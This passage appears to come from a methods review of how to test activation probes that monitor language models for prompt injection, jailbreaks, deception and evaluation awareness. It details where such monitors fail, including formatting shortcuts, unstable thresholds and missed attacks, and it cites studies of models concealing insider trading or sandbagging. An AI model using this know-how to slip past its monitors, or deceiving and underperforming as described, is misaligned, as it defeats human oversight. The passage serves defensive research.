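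A direct answer does not show where in the network the information is, or whether a linear probe could read it at the layer tested. Training a new probe on the new prompts checks this more directly. Natarajan and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets when trained and tested on the same dataset. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in those nine datasets, even though the default probe averaged only 0.689.

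But each new probe, like any probe tested on held-out toy pairs, could use whatever distinguished the two classes in its own dataset, including topic, phrasing and the instructions in the prompt. The new probes' scores show that the default probe had missed usable information, but not that the model represents deception the same way across all ten datasets.

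## Testing a probe on data it was not built from

Testing a probe on new examples from its own dataset cannot reveal a shortcut that works throughout that dataset, so researchers also have to test the probe on other data. The table lists the main options, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test data | What a good score supports | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same source | the property can be read from activations on data of this kind | any cue that the whole source shares |
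| New templates or topics | the probe does not depend on particular wordings or subjects | length, layout and labelling habits common to all the templates |
| A whole dataset left out | the probe transfers to data built in another way | cues that several datasets share |
| Matched negatives | the probe does not depend on the features that were matched | unmatched cues, and failures in new settings |
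| Logged deployment traffic | the probe works in this product at present | later changes in users, attackers or the product |

The order is approximate. A probe can reject matched negatives from a familiar application and still miss attacks in a new one, so one kind of test is not enough to support a claim about deployment.

### Leaving a whole dataset out

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains a probe on all but one of the datasets, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The researcher has to choose the layer or penalty using only the training datasets, as in nested cross-validation.

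Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to probes for malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, instructions hidden in emails, and ordinary emails and questions. A logistic-regression probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on an ordinary held-out test set. With each dataset left out in turn, its AUROC was 0.912.

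#### Why the ordinary test set did not help

All the prompts in the ordinary test set came from six datasets that had also supplied training prompts. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising a prompt's source often reveals its label. A linear classifier on the same layer's activations identified a prompt's source dataset 89.1% of the time.

This could matter a lot on the benchmark, because a classifier that scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would have an AUROC of 0.97.

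The table compares accuracy on the six datasets with their own test sets.

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Ordinary test set | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so the small gaps may mean little. The largest gap is on Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, so single-class datasets cannot fully explain the gaps. To look for the cause, Fomin also took a related probe and removed 14 features that depended heavily on particular datasets, but the probe's AUROC barely changed. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, changed accuracy on left-out data by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

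The gap was similar for Gemma-3-27B, which scored 0.920 on left-out datasets, and larger for two small Qwen models, which scored 0.845 and 0.829. For these three models, Fomin chose the layer by its accuracy on those same datasets, so the scores are probably a little too high.

A probe's average performance across datasets is a poor guide to its performance on any one of them. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The probe for the smallest Qwen model detected none of the InjecAgent attacks.

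Leaving out one dataset is a weak test if another closely resembles it, as AdvBench resembles HarmBench. Average accuracy on the two was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time and 44.6% when the training data contained neither. An audit found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and all the duplicates were harmless prompts. Leaving out one dataset does not remove its duplicates from the others, so scores on harmless prompts in the left-out dataset may be too high.

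#### Twenty-nine datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test on the same Llama model and layer with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. The two studies share an author, a company and many datasets, so this is not an independent replication.

The linear probe scored 0.998 in cross-validation and averaged 0.814 on left-out datasets. An attention probe did best of the five probe types, averaging 0.918. That average is slightly inflated because it is the highest of five test scores.

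At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the linear probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 38.9% on left-out datasets. David and colleagues reset the threshold for each left-out dataset using its labels, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably have done worse. At the default threshold of 0.5, all five probes flagged more than 97% of the harmless conversations in one left-out dataset of long exchanges involving software tools.

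#### Datasets with only one class

Only seven of the 29 datasets contain both malicious and harmless prompts. AUROC is undefined on the other 22, so the averages of 0.814 and 0.918 are computed from only those seven. For a single-class dataset, a researcher can report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is the detection rate if every prompt is malicious, or one minus the false-alarm rate if every prompt is harmless. Neither figure is informative alone, since a probe that flags everything scores 100% on a malicious-only dataset.

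Fomin's figure of 0.912 is a single AUROC computed on the pooled scores of all the left-out prompts. Pooling uses every dataset, but it compares the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which may be on different scales. In the larger study, a small neural network averaged 0.844 within the mixed datasets but only 0.747 when their prompts were pooled, because its scores were not comparable across datasets. A monitor with one threshold would have the same problem, so the pooled figure is useful, but it depends on whether scores are comparable across datasets as well as on how well prompts are ranked within them.

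*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compares the malicious prompts in each dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts, which gives an AUROC for every dataset that contains attacks. However, most of the attacks and harmless prompts come from different sources, so a probe can score well by recognising the style of the attack datasets.

They also show why results for individual datasets matter. They added a sentence after each prompt asking the model to read it carefully, and took the activation at the end of that sentence. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose on two datasets and fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on Mosscap, but the average barely changed. Asking the model to classify the prompt raised the average by 0.038, and asking it to do so with the meaningless labels A and B raised it by 0.036.

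#### From one dataset to many

Training on one dataset and testing on all the others is usually a harder test. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an earlier study of Llama-2-13b-chat, trained about 1,500 probes, one for each combination of eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. It divided each probe's accuracy on a dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and late layers, this ratio was above 80% for 36% of the probes. The probe that generalised best averaged 92.8%.

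The experimenter chose the best probe using validation examples and scored it on separate test examples. But both sets came from the same 18 datasets, so 92.8% does not estimate how well the probe would do on a new dataset. Recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy as a percentage of the best probe's, can also make a poor probe look good. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a balanced dataset with two answers. If the best probe scores only 62.5% there, guessing recovers 80% of its accuracy.

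### Matched negatives

A matched negative is a harmless example that resembles a positive example in everything except the property of interest. In October 2026, Kale and Vishwanath used matched negatives to test probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. They ran six open models in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

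In the usual evaluation, the positives are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs. The two groups also differ in where they occur in the conversation and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier that used only seven measurements of this kind, such as step number and prompt length, and none of the model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications.

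Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with three harmless versions of the same moment:

- **Clean twin:** the same point in the same task, without the injection.
- **Look-alike:** the injection's formatting around a harmless notice, such as news that a meeting has moved.
- **Harmless instruction:** a request to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop.

For four of the models, the match between twins was checked by inserting the injections into clean runs. This reproduced the attacked prompt exactly in 85–89% of cases.

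The standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the usual evaluation but 0.87 against clean twins. Kale and Vishwanath then expanded the training data with clean twins, look-alikes, and attacks stripped of their formatting. The table gives medians over the six models, with the percentages flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

| Applications | Probe | AUROC against clean twins | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Unformatted attacks flagged |
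|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Familiar | new classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 97% |
| Familiar | new classifier, matched data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 96% |
| New | standard probe | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| New | new classifier, standard data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 89% |
| New | new classifier, matched data | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 58% |

In familiar applications, AUROC rose from 0.87 back to 0.98 with the matched data, but almost half of that rise came from changing the classifier. The data contributed more to the reduction in false alarms, especially for look-alikes.

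Close matching mattered more than the amount of harmless data. With the same classifier and layer, adding clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation reduced it only to 45%.

The training data removed only part of the probe's dependence on formatting. All the training look-alikes used the same attack format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices in two other formats, the improved probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. It also flagged 33% of the harmless instructions, none of which had appeared in training.

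AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account details within each application, such as a bank account number. A probe could learn to recognise these details, so some of its success in familiar applications may not come from detecting injections in general.

#### New applications

Kale and Vishwanath tested their probes on new applications by training on two of the four applications and testing on the other two, for all six possible pairs. The probe trained on matched data raised far fewer false alarms than the standard probe but was only slightly better at ranking attacks above their clean twins (0.92 against 0.90). At the default threshold, it also missed more attacks, flagging only 58% of those without formatting.

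The benefit depended on the model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean twins, detection rose from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B but fell from 59% to 54% on Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Training on three applications instead of two changed the AUROC by at most 0.04.

A classifier trained on the matched data, using word counts from the latest tool output, did even better against clean twins, with an AUROC of 0.99 in both familiar and new applications. A high score against clean twins is therefore good evidence that a detector responds to the injected text, but not that it needs the model's activations. The probe did better than the word-count classifier on unformatted attacks in new applications, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.78.

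#### Deception probes and their negatives

The choice of negatives also matters for deception probes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B in situations unlike the probes' training pairs, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive replies from unrelated conversations, but that the methods performed about equally well at distinguishing them from honest replies.

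Kale and Vishwanath also cite the same work's finding that a probe fired on conversations about deception even when the reply was honest. Testing the probe only on ordinary conversations would not have revealed this problem, because they rarely mention deception.

### Thresholds and base rates

AUROC does not depend on how common positives are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are positive, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

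$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A probe with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of $0.9/(0.9+0.01)$, or 99%, on balanced data. If only one prompt in 10,000 is positive, a million prompts contain 100 positives and 999,900 negatives. The probe catches 90 of the positives and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%.

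Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the probe miss more attacks. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, the Llama probe detected 55.6% of jailbreaks when its false-alarm rate was 3%, and 20.4% when the rate was 0.4%. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, only about 0.5% of alarms would be correct even at the higher threshold.

Low precision may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes more computation. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the workload of such a system, assuming that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. In familiar applications at the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs for a second check, compared with 74,000 for the probe trained on matched data. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours of checking compared with 21.

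A probe's AUROC can fall slightly while its detection rate at a low false-alarm rate falls much more. David and colleagues added about three ordinary typing errors to each test prompt, mostly near the end. The linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. They reduced the drop in detection rate to 0.6 points by adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the prompt, then retraining the probe on the activation at the end of that passage.

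#### What zero false alarms means

If a probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate may still be as high as 0.1%. At a true rate of $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms is $(1-f)^{3{,}000}$, which is about 5% when $f=0.001$. With no false alarms on $n$ independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is therefore about $3/n$, but the bound is weaker if the prompts share templates.

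Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is positive and a probe detects 90% of positives. If its false-alarm rate were 0.1%, only 8% of its alarms would be correct. Showing that at least half would be correct requires testing the probe on about 33,000 independent harmless prompts without a false alarm.

The false-alarm rate a threshold will produce on new prompts is also uncertain. Suppose a researcher aims for a rate of 1% by setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 harmless prompts. The true rate on similar prompts could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

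#### When a threshold moves to new data

A probe's scores can shift when the data change, as in the pooled results. In Fomin's test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across left-out datasets. Setting the threshold on separate validation data isn't enough if those data differ from deployment prompts, as happened with Kramár and colleagues' averaged probe on very long prompts.

Kale and Vishwanath measured how well thresholds transfer. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. On new tasks in those applications, the probe trained on matched data flagged between 0% and 11% of normal outputs, depending on the model. In new applications, it flagged between 1% and 7%.

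They also measured how many successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) each probe flagged in new applications. The table compares two ways of setting the threshold and gives medians over the six models.

| Normal outputs used to set the threshold | Standard probe | Probe trained on matched data |
|---|---|---|
| training applications | 80% | 82% |
| the new application | 87% | 74% |

The standard probe therefore detected more attacks when its threshold came from the new application's own traffic. At a threshold that flags only about 1% of normal outputs, most clean twins no longer trigger an alarm, so the standard probe's main weakness matters less. Which probe is better depends partly on whether normal traffic from the new application is available before launch.

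### Logged deployment traffic

Logs from the product itself are closest to the inputs a monitor will receive, but they usually have no labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic prompts. One of their test sets, a partial substitute for product logs, contained real multi-turn conversations between people and an AI assistant. GPT-4o labeled these conversations, so the scores on this set partly measure agreement with GPT-4o.

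Bajwa and Poesio report that their attention probe rivalled fine-tuned language-model monitors while using up to a million times less computation. David and Fomin cite a less favourable comparison from the same study, in which probes detected 43% of high-stakes interactions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the best language-model monitor detected about 55%.

A team can estimate a probe's false-alarm rate from unlabelled logs if positives are rare. Nearly all the traffic is then harmless, so the share of prompts flagged is close to the false-alarm rate. More exactly, if positives make up a share $\pi$ of the traffic and the probe flags a share $q$, the false-alarm rate is at most $q/(1-\pi)$. The team can therefore set a threshold on recent traffic without any examples of attacks.

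Missed attacks are much harder to count. In the earlier example with a million prompts, the probe flags about 10,000 and leaves 990,000 unflagged. Suppose reviewers check every flagged prompt and find 90 attacks, then check 3,000 random unflagged prompts and find none. Up to 0.1% of the unflagged prompts, or about 990, could still be attacks, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. Checking the unflagged prompts with the highest scores may find some missed attacks sooner, but it does not find attacks with low scores.

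A team can also insert known attacks into logged conversations and count how many the probe catches, using the original conversations as clean controls. This measures detection in realistic conversations, but only for the attacks the team thought to include. Attackers who know about the probe may also write attacks to evade it, and neither this test nor past traffic can measure how well the probe detects those.

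## Auditing a published probe and reporting one's own

To audit a published probe, a reader finds out which data was used to make each choice behind its score, estimates how much those choices could have raised the score, and checks which of the paper's claims depend on that score. Probes for evaluation awareness are good candidates for an audit because several teams have applied nearly the same method to the same test set since 2025.

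### The 480 probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. One of their training sets, Simple Contrastive, has 203 multiple-choice questions that ask the model whether it knows it is being evaluated. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and fitted a difference-of-means probe for each of the model's 80 layers, using the activations at the answers. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto the probe's direction and averaged the results.

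They used five training datasets, one of them in two ways, to train six sets of 80 probes, or 480 in all. They scored the probes on one subset of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. That subset, stages_oversight, mixes evaluation prompts with deployment prompts.

| Choice | Data that settled it |
|---|---|
| Direction at each layer | the training datasets |
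| Best layer for each set of 80 probes | SAD |
| Threshold | SAD |
| Which of the six best probes to use afterwards | SAD and five other datasets |

The AUROCs of the six best layers ranged from 0.642 to 0.829 on SAD. All six are test-selected scores, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same prompts to pick the layers and to score them.

### How much inflation is possible

The appendix lists 400 SAD prompts for validation. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, reports the same total, split evenly between evaluation and deployment prompts.

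With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.816 has a standard error of about 0.021. If all 80 layers were equally good, the highest measured AUROC would exceed the true value by an average of 0.016 when the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by 0.052 when they are independent, according to the formula for the expected maximum. The true excess is probably nearer the lower figure, because layers' errors are usually correlated. It could be larger if many of the prompts come from a few sources.

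A second problem with the highest score, 0.829, is that the 400 SAD prompts used to score the probe probably include all those used to train it. The probe was trained on 280 SAD prompts, which the appendix describes as a 0.7 portion of the subset, and 280 is 70% of 400. Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether they removed the overlap, but they were aware of the risk and calculated their validation results both with and without SAD.

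The Simple Contrastive probe is better evidence. It scored 0.816 at layer 23, and its training questions were written separately by the researchers and a language model.

### Which claims survive

The claim that these activations separate SAD's evaluation prompts from its deployment prompts still holds. Subtracting the full 0.052 from the Simple Contrastive score leaves 0.764, well above the 0.584 from prompt length and the 0.598 from counting special characters.

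The random baseline is less convincing. Nguyen and colleagues drew random directions only at the layer they had already chosen, where the directions scored 0.517. A fair comparison would draw a random direction at every layer, keep the best one and repeat this many times. With shuffled labels, the best of 80 independent layers would average about 0.57 on this test set. Random directions could score higher, because they can reflect real differences between the two kinds of prompt. Choosing the best layer is still unlikely to explain a score of 0.816, but the reported significance level of $p<0.0001$ does not account for that choice.

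Surface features are a more serious concern. Length and special characters don't capture wording, so a classifier based on word counts would have been a stronger baseline. In the two-by-two experiment described earlier, a similar probe labelled prompts mostly by their layout.

The conclusion by Nguyen and colleagues that the early layers encode evaluation awareness most distinctly is weaker. Four of the six best probes were at layer 23 or 24. This agreement among four training sets is some evidence, but all four layers were picked on the same 400 prompts, so the same sampling errors could have favoured them all. The paper also cites the score of 0.642 at layer 71 as a sign that later layers do worse. But layer 71 was the best layer for its training set, so that set's probes at layers 23 and 24 scored no higher. The low score therefore reflects the training set more than the layer.

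#### Results on other datasets

Nguyen and colleagues kept each probe's layer and threshold fixed when they applied it to other data, so layer selection did not inflate these results. They used three benchmarks as evaluation prompts and two collections of user queries or instructions as deployment prompts. They preferred the Simple Contrastive probe partly because it generalised best.

Picking one probe out of six is a much smaller search than picking one layer out of 80. If six probes each had a true accuracy of 0.9, the highest accuracy measured on 1,000 independent prompts would exceed 0.9 by about 0.012 on average, and by less if the probes' errors were correlated. So the probe's success on these datasets is evidence that it transfers. But each dataset contains only one class, and benchmark questions look different from user requests, so the probe may have transferred by recognising format.

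They then applied the probe to four datasets designed to test models for deception. It classified the following shares as tests:

- 100% of the insider-trading scenarios
- 94.2% of the sandbagging prompts, which ask the model to underperform on purpose
- 80.6% of the role-playing prompts
- 37.0% of the AI Liar prompts

None of these datasets influenced the choice of layer, threshold or probe, so the percentages are free of selection bias, but they depend on a threshold set on a different kind of prompt. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts the probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that it misclassified some users' maths problems as tests. They suggest that these deception tests look artificial to the model. That may be right, but a probe that responds to structure could give the same percentages.

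There is little evidence that the model acts on this information. When Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering the model with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while telling it in a few sentences that it was deployed recovered 83%.

The code and data are public, so anyone who can run the model could measure the inflation instead of relying on these estimates. Repeatedly splitting the SAD prompts in half would be enough.

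### A scaling law built on best layers

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that evaluation awareness grows as a power law with model size. For each model, they scored a probe at every layer on 400 SAD prompts and plotted how far the best layer's score was from 0.5. They therefore chose each model's layer on the test data. Using the distance also treats scores equally far above and below 0.5 as the same.

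Choosing layers this way tends to favour larger models because they usually have more layers. With a true AUROC of 0.75 and 400 prompts, the best of 80 equally good layers would score about 0.02 higher on average than the best of 12 if the layers' errors were independent, and about 0.006 higher if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. The extra layers could therefore slightly inflate an upward trend with model size, but they could not produce a large one on their own.

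A later study also suggests that depth matters little. Manek used the same training questions and test prompts on 11 models, with more sizes per family. Their best-layer AUROCs were:

| Family | Smallest to largest model | Best-layer AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.873, 0.694 |

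Manek also chose each layer on the test data, which should favour the deeper models. But the scores fell with size in Gemma and showed no steady trend in Qwen, so selection bias cannot explain the absence of the power law. Some of the smaller differences, such as 0.754 against 0.730, are within sampling error.

The choice of models probably affected the scaling law more than depth did. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of the main analysis because its scores followed an unusual pattern across layers, which they linked to reports that Qwen's training data included some benchmarks. In their appendix, Qwen's scores did not rise with model size. They kept Gemma-3-27B, although its pattern was also unusual, with a peak at layer 3. The paper reports 15 models in total but names only ten from the families it kept, so the total may include Qwen.

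Manek checked whether the models had memorised the SAD prompts. Given the first 60% of a question, no model reproduced the rest closely, and all 11 predicted these prompts less well than similar prompts from another part of SAD. Both results are evidence against simple memorisation, though a model could still have been trained on text about AI evaluations in general. Excluding Qwen therefore needs a better justification, ideally a rule fixed before anyone saw its scores.

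### A best layer of 0.86 and an average of 0.56

A table in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) gives the best layer's AUROC on SAD prompts and the average over all layers for each of 36 model variants. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best layer scores 0.860 and the average is 0.556. Across the 36 variants, the best-layer scores average 0.729 and the layer averages 0.526.

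Nayan and colleagues say that a large gap between the best layer's score and the average across layers implies that the signal sits in particular layers. But the maximum always exceeds the average when scores vary, so the gap could also arise because the best layer scored well by chance.

Chance alone cannot explain the score of 0.860. If the test used all 400 prompts, the best score among 15 layers with no signal would average about 0.55. Nayan and colleagues used a subset and do not give its size, but chance would produce 0.860 on average only if the subset had about ten prompts. Chance more plausibly explains the lowest score in the table, 0.595 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. With 120 prompts, the best score among its 31 layers could average about 0.61 by chance if the layers' errors were independent.

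A layer may also score well through luck that a larger sample of SAD prompts would not remove. SAD's two classes may differ in length, format and topic, and the probe's direction, which changes from layer to layer, may happen to line up with one of these differences at some layer. That layer would then score well on SAD but not on other data.

The average AUROC across layers can also mislead, since it can be near 0.5 even when many layers carry a signal. A layer with an AUROC of 0.3 separates the classes as well as one with 0.7, but in the opposite direction, and the two average to 0.5. A chart of every layer's AUROC would help to distinguish this case from one with no signal. A broad peak across neighbouring layers is more likely to be real than a single high point, since neighbouring layers usually hold similar activations.

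#### Does the best layer stay the same?

Nayan and colleagues report the best layer for ten Gemma models on several sets of prompts. When they added instructions to the SAD prompts, such as a request for a particular output format, the best layer moved by at most two layers in every model. When they switched to prompts from the two-by-two experiment, it moved much further in most models:

| Gemma model | Best layer on SAD | Best layer on two-by-two prompts |
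|---|---|---|
| 2 2B | 16 | 16 |
| 2 2B Instruct | 22 | 13 |
| 2 9B | 4 | 4 |
| 2 9B Instruct | 4 | 12 |
| 3 1B | 16 | 15 |
| 3 1B Instruct | 11 | 8 |
| 3 4B | 32 | 2 |
| 3 4B Instruct | 13 | 33 |
| 3 12B | 46 | 2 |
| 3 12B Instruct | 16 | 47 |

The best layer's stability on the altered SAD prompts is weak evidence, because those prompts kept the same underlying questions and therefore many of the same sampling errors. The best layer changed on the two-by-two prompts, which shows that it depends on the test set. Either the signal is easiest to read at different layers in different kinds of prompt, or picking the highest-scoring layer picks up accidental differences. Either way, a claim about where a model represents evaluation awareness needs more than one dataset.

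The average best-layer score fell only slightly, from 0.730 on SAD to 0.700 on the two-by-two prompts, but Nayan and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each set. The score on the two-by-two prompts at the layer chosen on SAD would be much more informative. It is available only for the two models whose best layer was the same on both sets, which scored 0.680 and 0.712 on the two-by-two prompts.

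Manek makes a stronger claim about layers. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer was late in most of the smaller models and earlier in the largest ones. Manek interprets this as a change in where the network represents evaluation context. Four of Manek's models also appear in the table by Nayan and colleagues, so the results can be compared. Depth here is the best layer's position as a fraction of the network.

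| Model | Manek: AUROC | Manek: depth | Nayan and colleagues: AUROC | Nayan and colleagues: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.687 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.707 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.860 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.696 | 0.44 |

The Llama results match closely, as they should when two teams use almost the same method and test prompts. But Gemma 2 9B peaked near the end of the network in Manek's study and near the start, at layer 4, in the study by Nayan and colleagues. The table uses Nayan and colleagues' instruction-tuned versions, but their base version of Gemma 2 9B also peaked at layer 4, so the choice of version does not explain the difference. Manek's Gemma trend is based on only three models, and Gemma 2 9B is the middle one.

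#### Comparisons that favour the probe

Nayan and colleagues also compare each model's best-layer probe score on SAD with how well the model itself identifies evaluation transcripts from another dataset. The probe scores higher for nearly every model, and they conclude that models hold more information than their behaviour reveals. But the probe's score is the highest of 15 to 47 tries, while the model's score comes from one try on different data.

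Manek's comparison is closer because the probe and the model classified the same SAD prompts. But it still compares two different measures, the best layer's AUROC and the accuracy of the model's answers.

For a fair comparison, the researcher would choose the layer on separate prompts and compute the AUROC of the model's own probability for the word "evaluation". The researcher could also use those separate prompts to choose the best prompt wording for the model. Manek tried only one wording and acknowledges that others might change the result.

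### A probe built from separate pairs

The August 2026 study *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probe from 16 contrast pairs, none of which came from the datasets used for evaluation. In each pair, one prompt says that the model is talking to a real user, and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The experimenters set the threshold on 400 calibration prompts from two benchmarks and from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. They then tested the probe on 100 further chats and 100 prompts from a third benchmark, MASK, and repeated the test with ten random samples.

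This design prevents several problems in the earlier studies. The probe cannot have memorised the test prompts, and the benchmark used for testing had no influence on the threshold. But the main result, an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, still relies on picking that layer from the test curves. Using the calibration prompts to choose the layer as well as the threshold would have produced a held-out score without any new data.

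The inflation is probably small. An AUROC of 0.7 measured on one test sample has a standard error of 0.037, and averaging ten samples reduces this to about 0.012 if they share no prompts. The highest score among 80 equally good layers would then be too high by 0.009 to 0.028. The samples share some chats, so the inflation could be somewhat larger.

Using a different benchmark for the final test revealed a failure that more calibration prompts would not have revealed. In the middle layers of Nemotron-49B, the probe's scores, averaged over all tokens, gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK. Higher scores, which had indicated evaluation on the calibration benchmarks, indicated deployment on MASK. The experimenters regard this as a real separation whose sign depends on the benchmark, but it would be a failure for a monitor with a fixed threshold.

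The study also gives a good example of a fair baseline. The experimenters tested whether the probe's score for a prompt predicts how clearly the model mentions being tested in its response. They took the highest correlation at any layer, which reached 0.188 in Qwen3-32B. They did the same for random directions, taking the highest value over all layers and ten random seeds. In four of the six models, the random directions did better than the probe. A reader who saw only the probe's correlations might have inferred a weak relationship in every model.

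The proportion of responses that received a positive score depended heavily on the grading scale. The experimenters had a language model grade the responses on a strict scale from 0 to 3, and again on a loosely defined scale from 0 to 100. For the post-trained Olmo models, the strict scale gave 3% to 6% of responses a positive score, while the loose scale gave 57% to 67%. In most of the disagreements they inspected, the response discussed the instructions without mentioning a test. They published both sets of results, and under either scale the probe was no more strongly linked to the scores than random directions were.

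### What to report

Most of the problems in this line of work would have been easy to assess, or to avoid, if each paper had reported the following:

1. **How many configurations were tried.** The count should include options that the researchers dropped early. Nguyen and colleagues state theirs clearly, as six datasets by 80 layers. Chat templates, token positions and excluded models count too. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates on one model, and the one they used in the main analysis gave by far the highest peak.
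2. **Which data settled each choice.** A table like the one for the 480 probes is enough. If the same dataset appears beside a choice and beside the headline score, the score is test-selected.
3. **The score at every layer.** Researchers should publish these as numbers, for both the selection set and the test set. A chart shows the shape of the curve, but a reader needs the numbers to calculate a selection penalty. The AUROCs should not be folded, so that reversed layers remain visible.
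4. **An interval based on independent groups.** The report should name the unit that was resampled, such as the pair or template. If the probe was trained on very few pairs, the interval should also reflect how the direction would change with different ones. The August study's error bands cover ten test samples, but every sample used the same 16 training pairs.
5. **Baselines with equal freedom.** Researchers should give each baseline as many options as the probe and choose among them using the same data.
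6. **A final test frozen beforehand.** The researchers should say what they fixed, when they fixed it, and whether they had already seen any results on the test data.

A report on the invented dataset about beginners could fit into one paragraph. The researcher might write that they fitted 160 probes, one for each combination of 32 layers and five penalty strengths, and chose layer 14 using ten templates kept for selection. Layers 11 to 17 scored about the same on those templates. On 30 new templates with new activities, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.87 from resampling templates. A word-count classifier tuned on the same ten selection templates scored 0.70 on the new ones. A reader can then see that the score is held out, that layer 14 did not stand out from nearby layers, and that the probe detects more than the choice of words.

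#### Freezing the final test

A researcher freezes a test by fixing the probe, the layer, the threshold, the measure of success and any rules for excluding examples before looking at the test results. Saving the code and a dated copy of the plan makes this easy for others to check. The researcher can keep exploring on other data, but must publish the frozen result whatever it is.

A 2026 experiment on deception probes followed this procedure. The experimenter suspected that the effect of a reply's format depended on which tokens the probe averaged over. After exploratory runs on two models, the experimenter chose to compare averaging over the whole reply with averaging over its last four tokens. The experimenter fixed that comparison and a single measure of success before running the test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 912 replies.

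Rewriting every reply as a fixed sentence raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 when the probe averaged over the whole reply, and lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 when the probe used only the last four tokens. The difference between these two changes, which was the measure fixed in advance, was 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The exploratory data had suggested the four-token window, but the window was not adjusted after that, so choosing it this way could not inflate the result.

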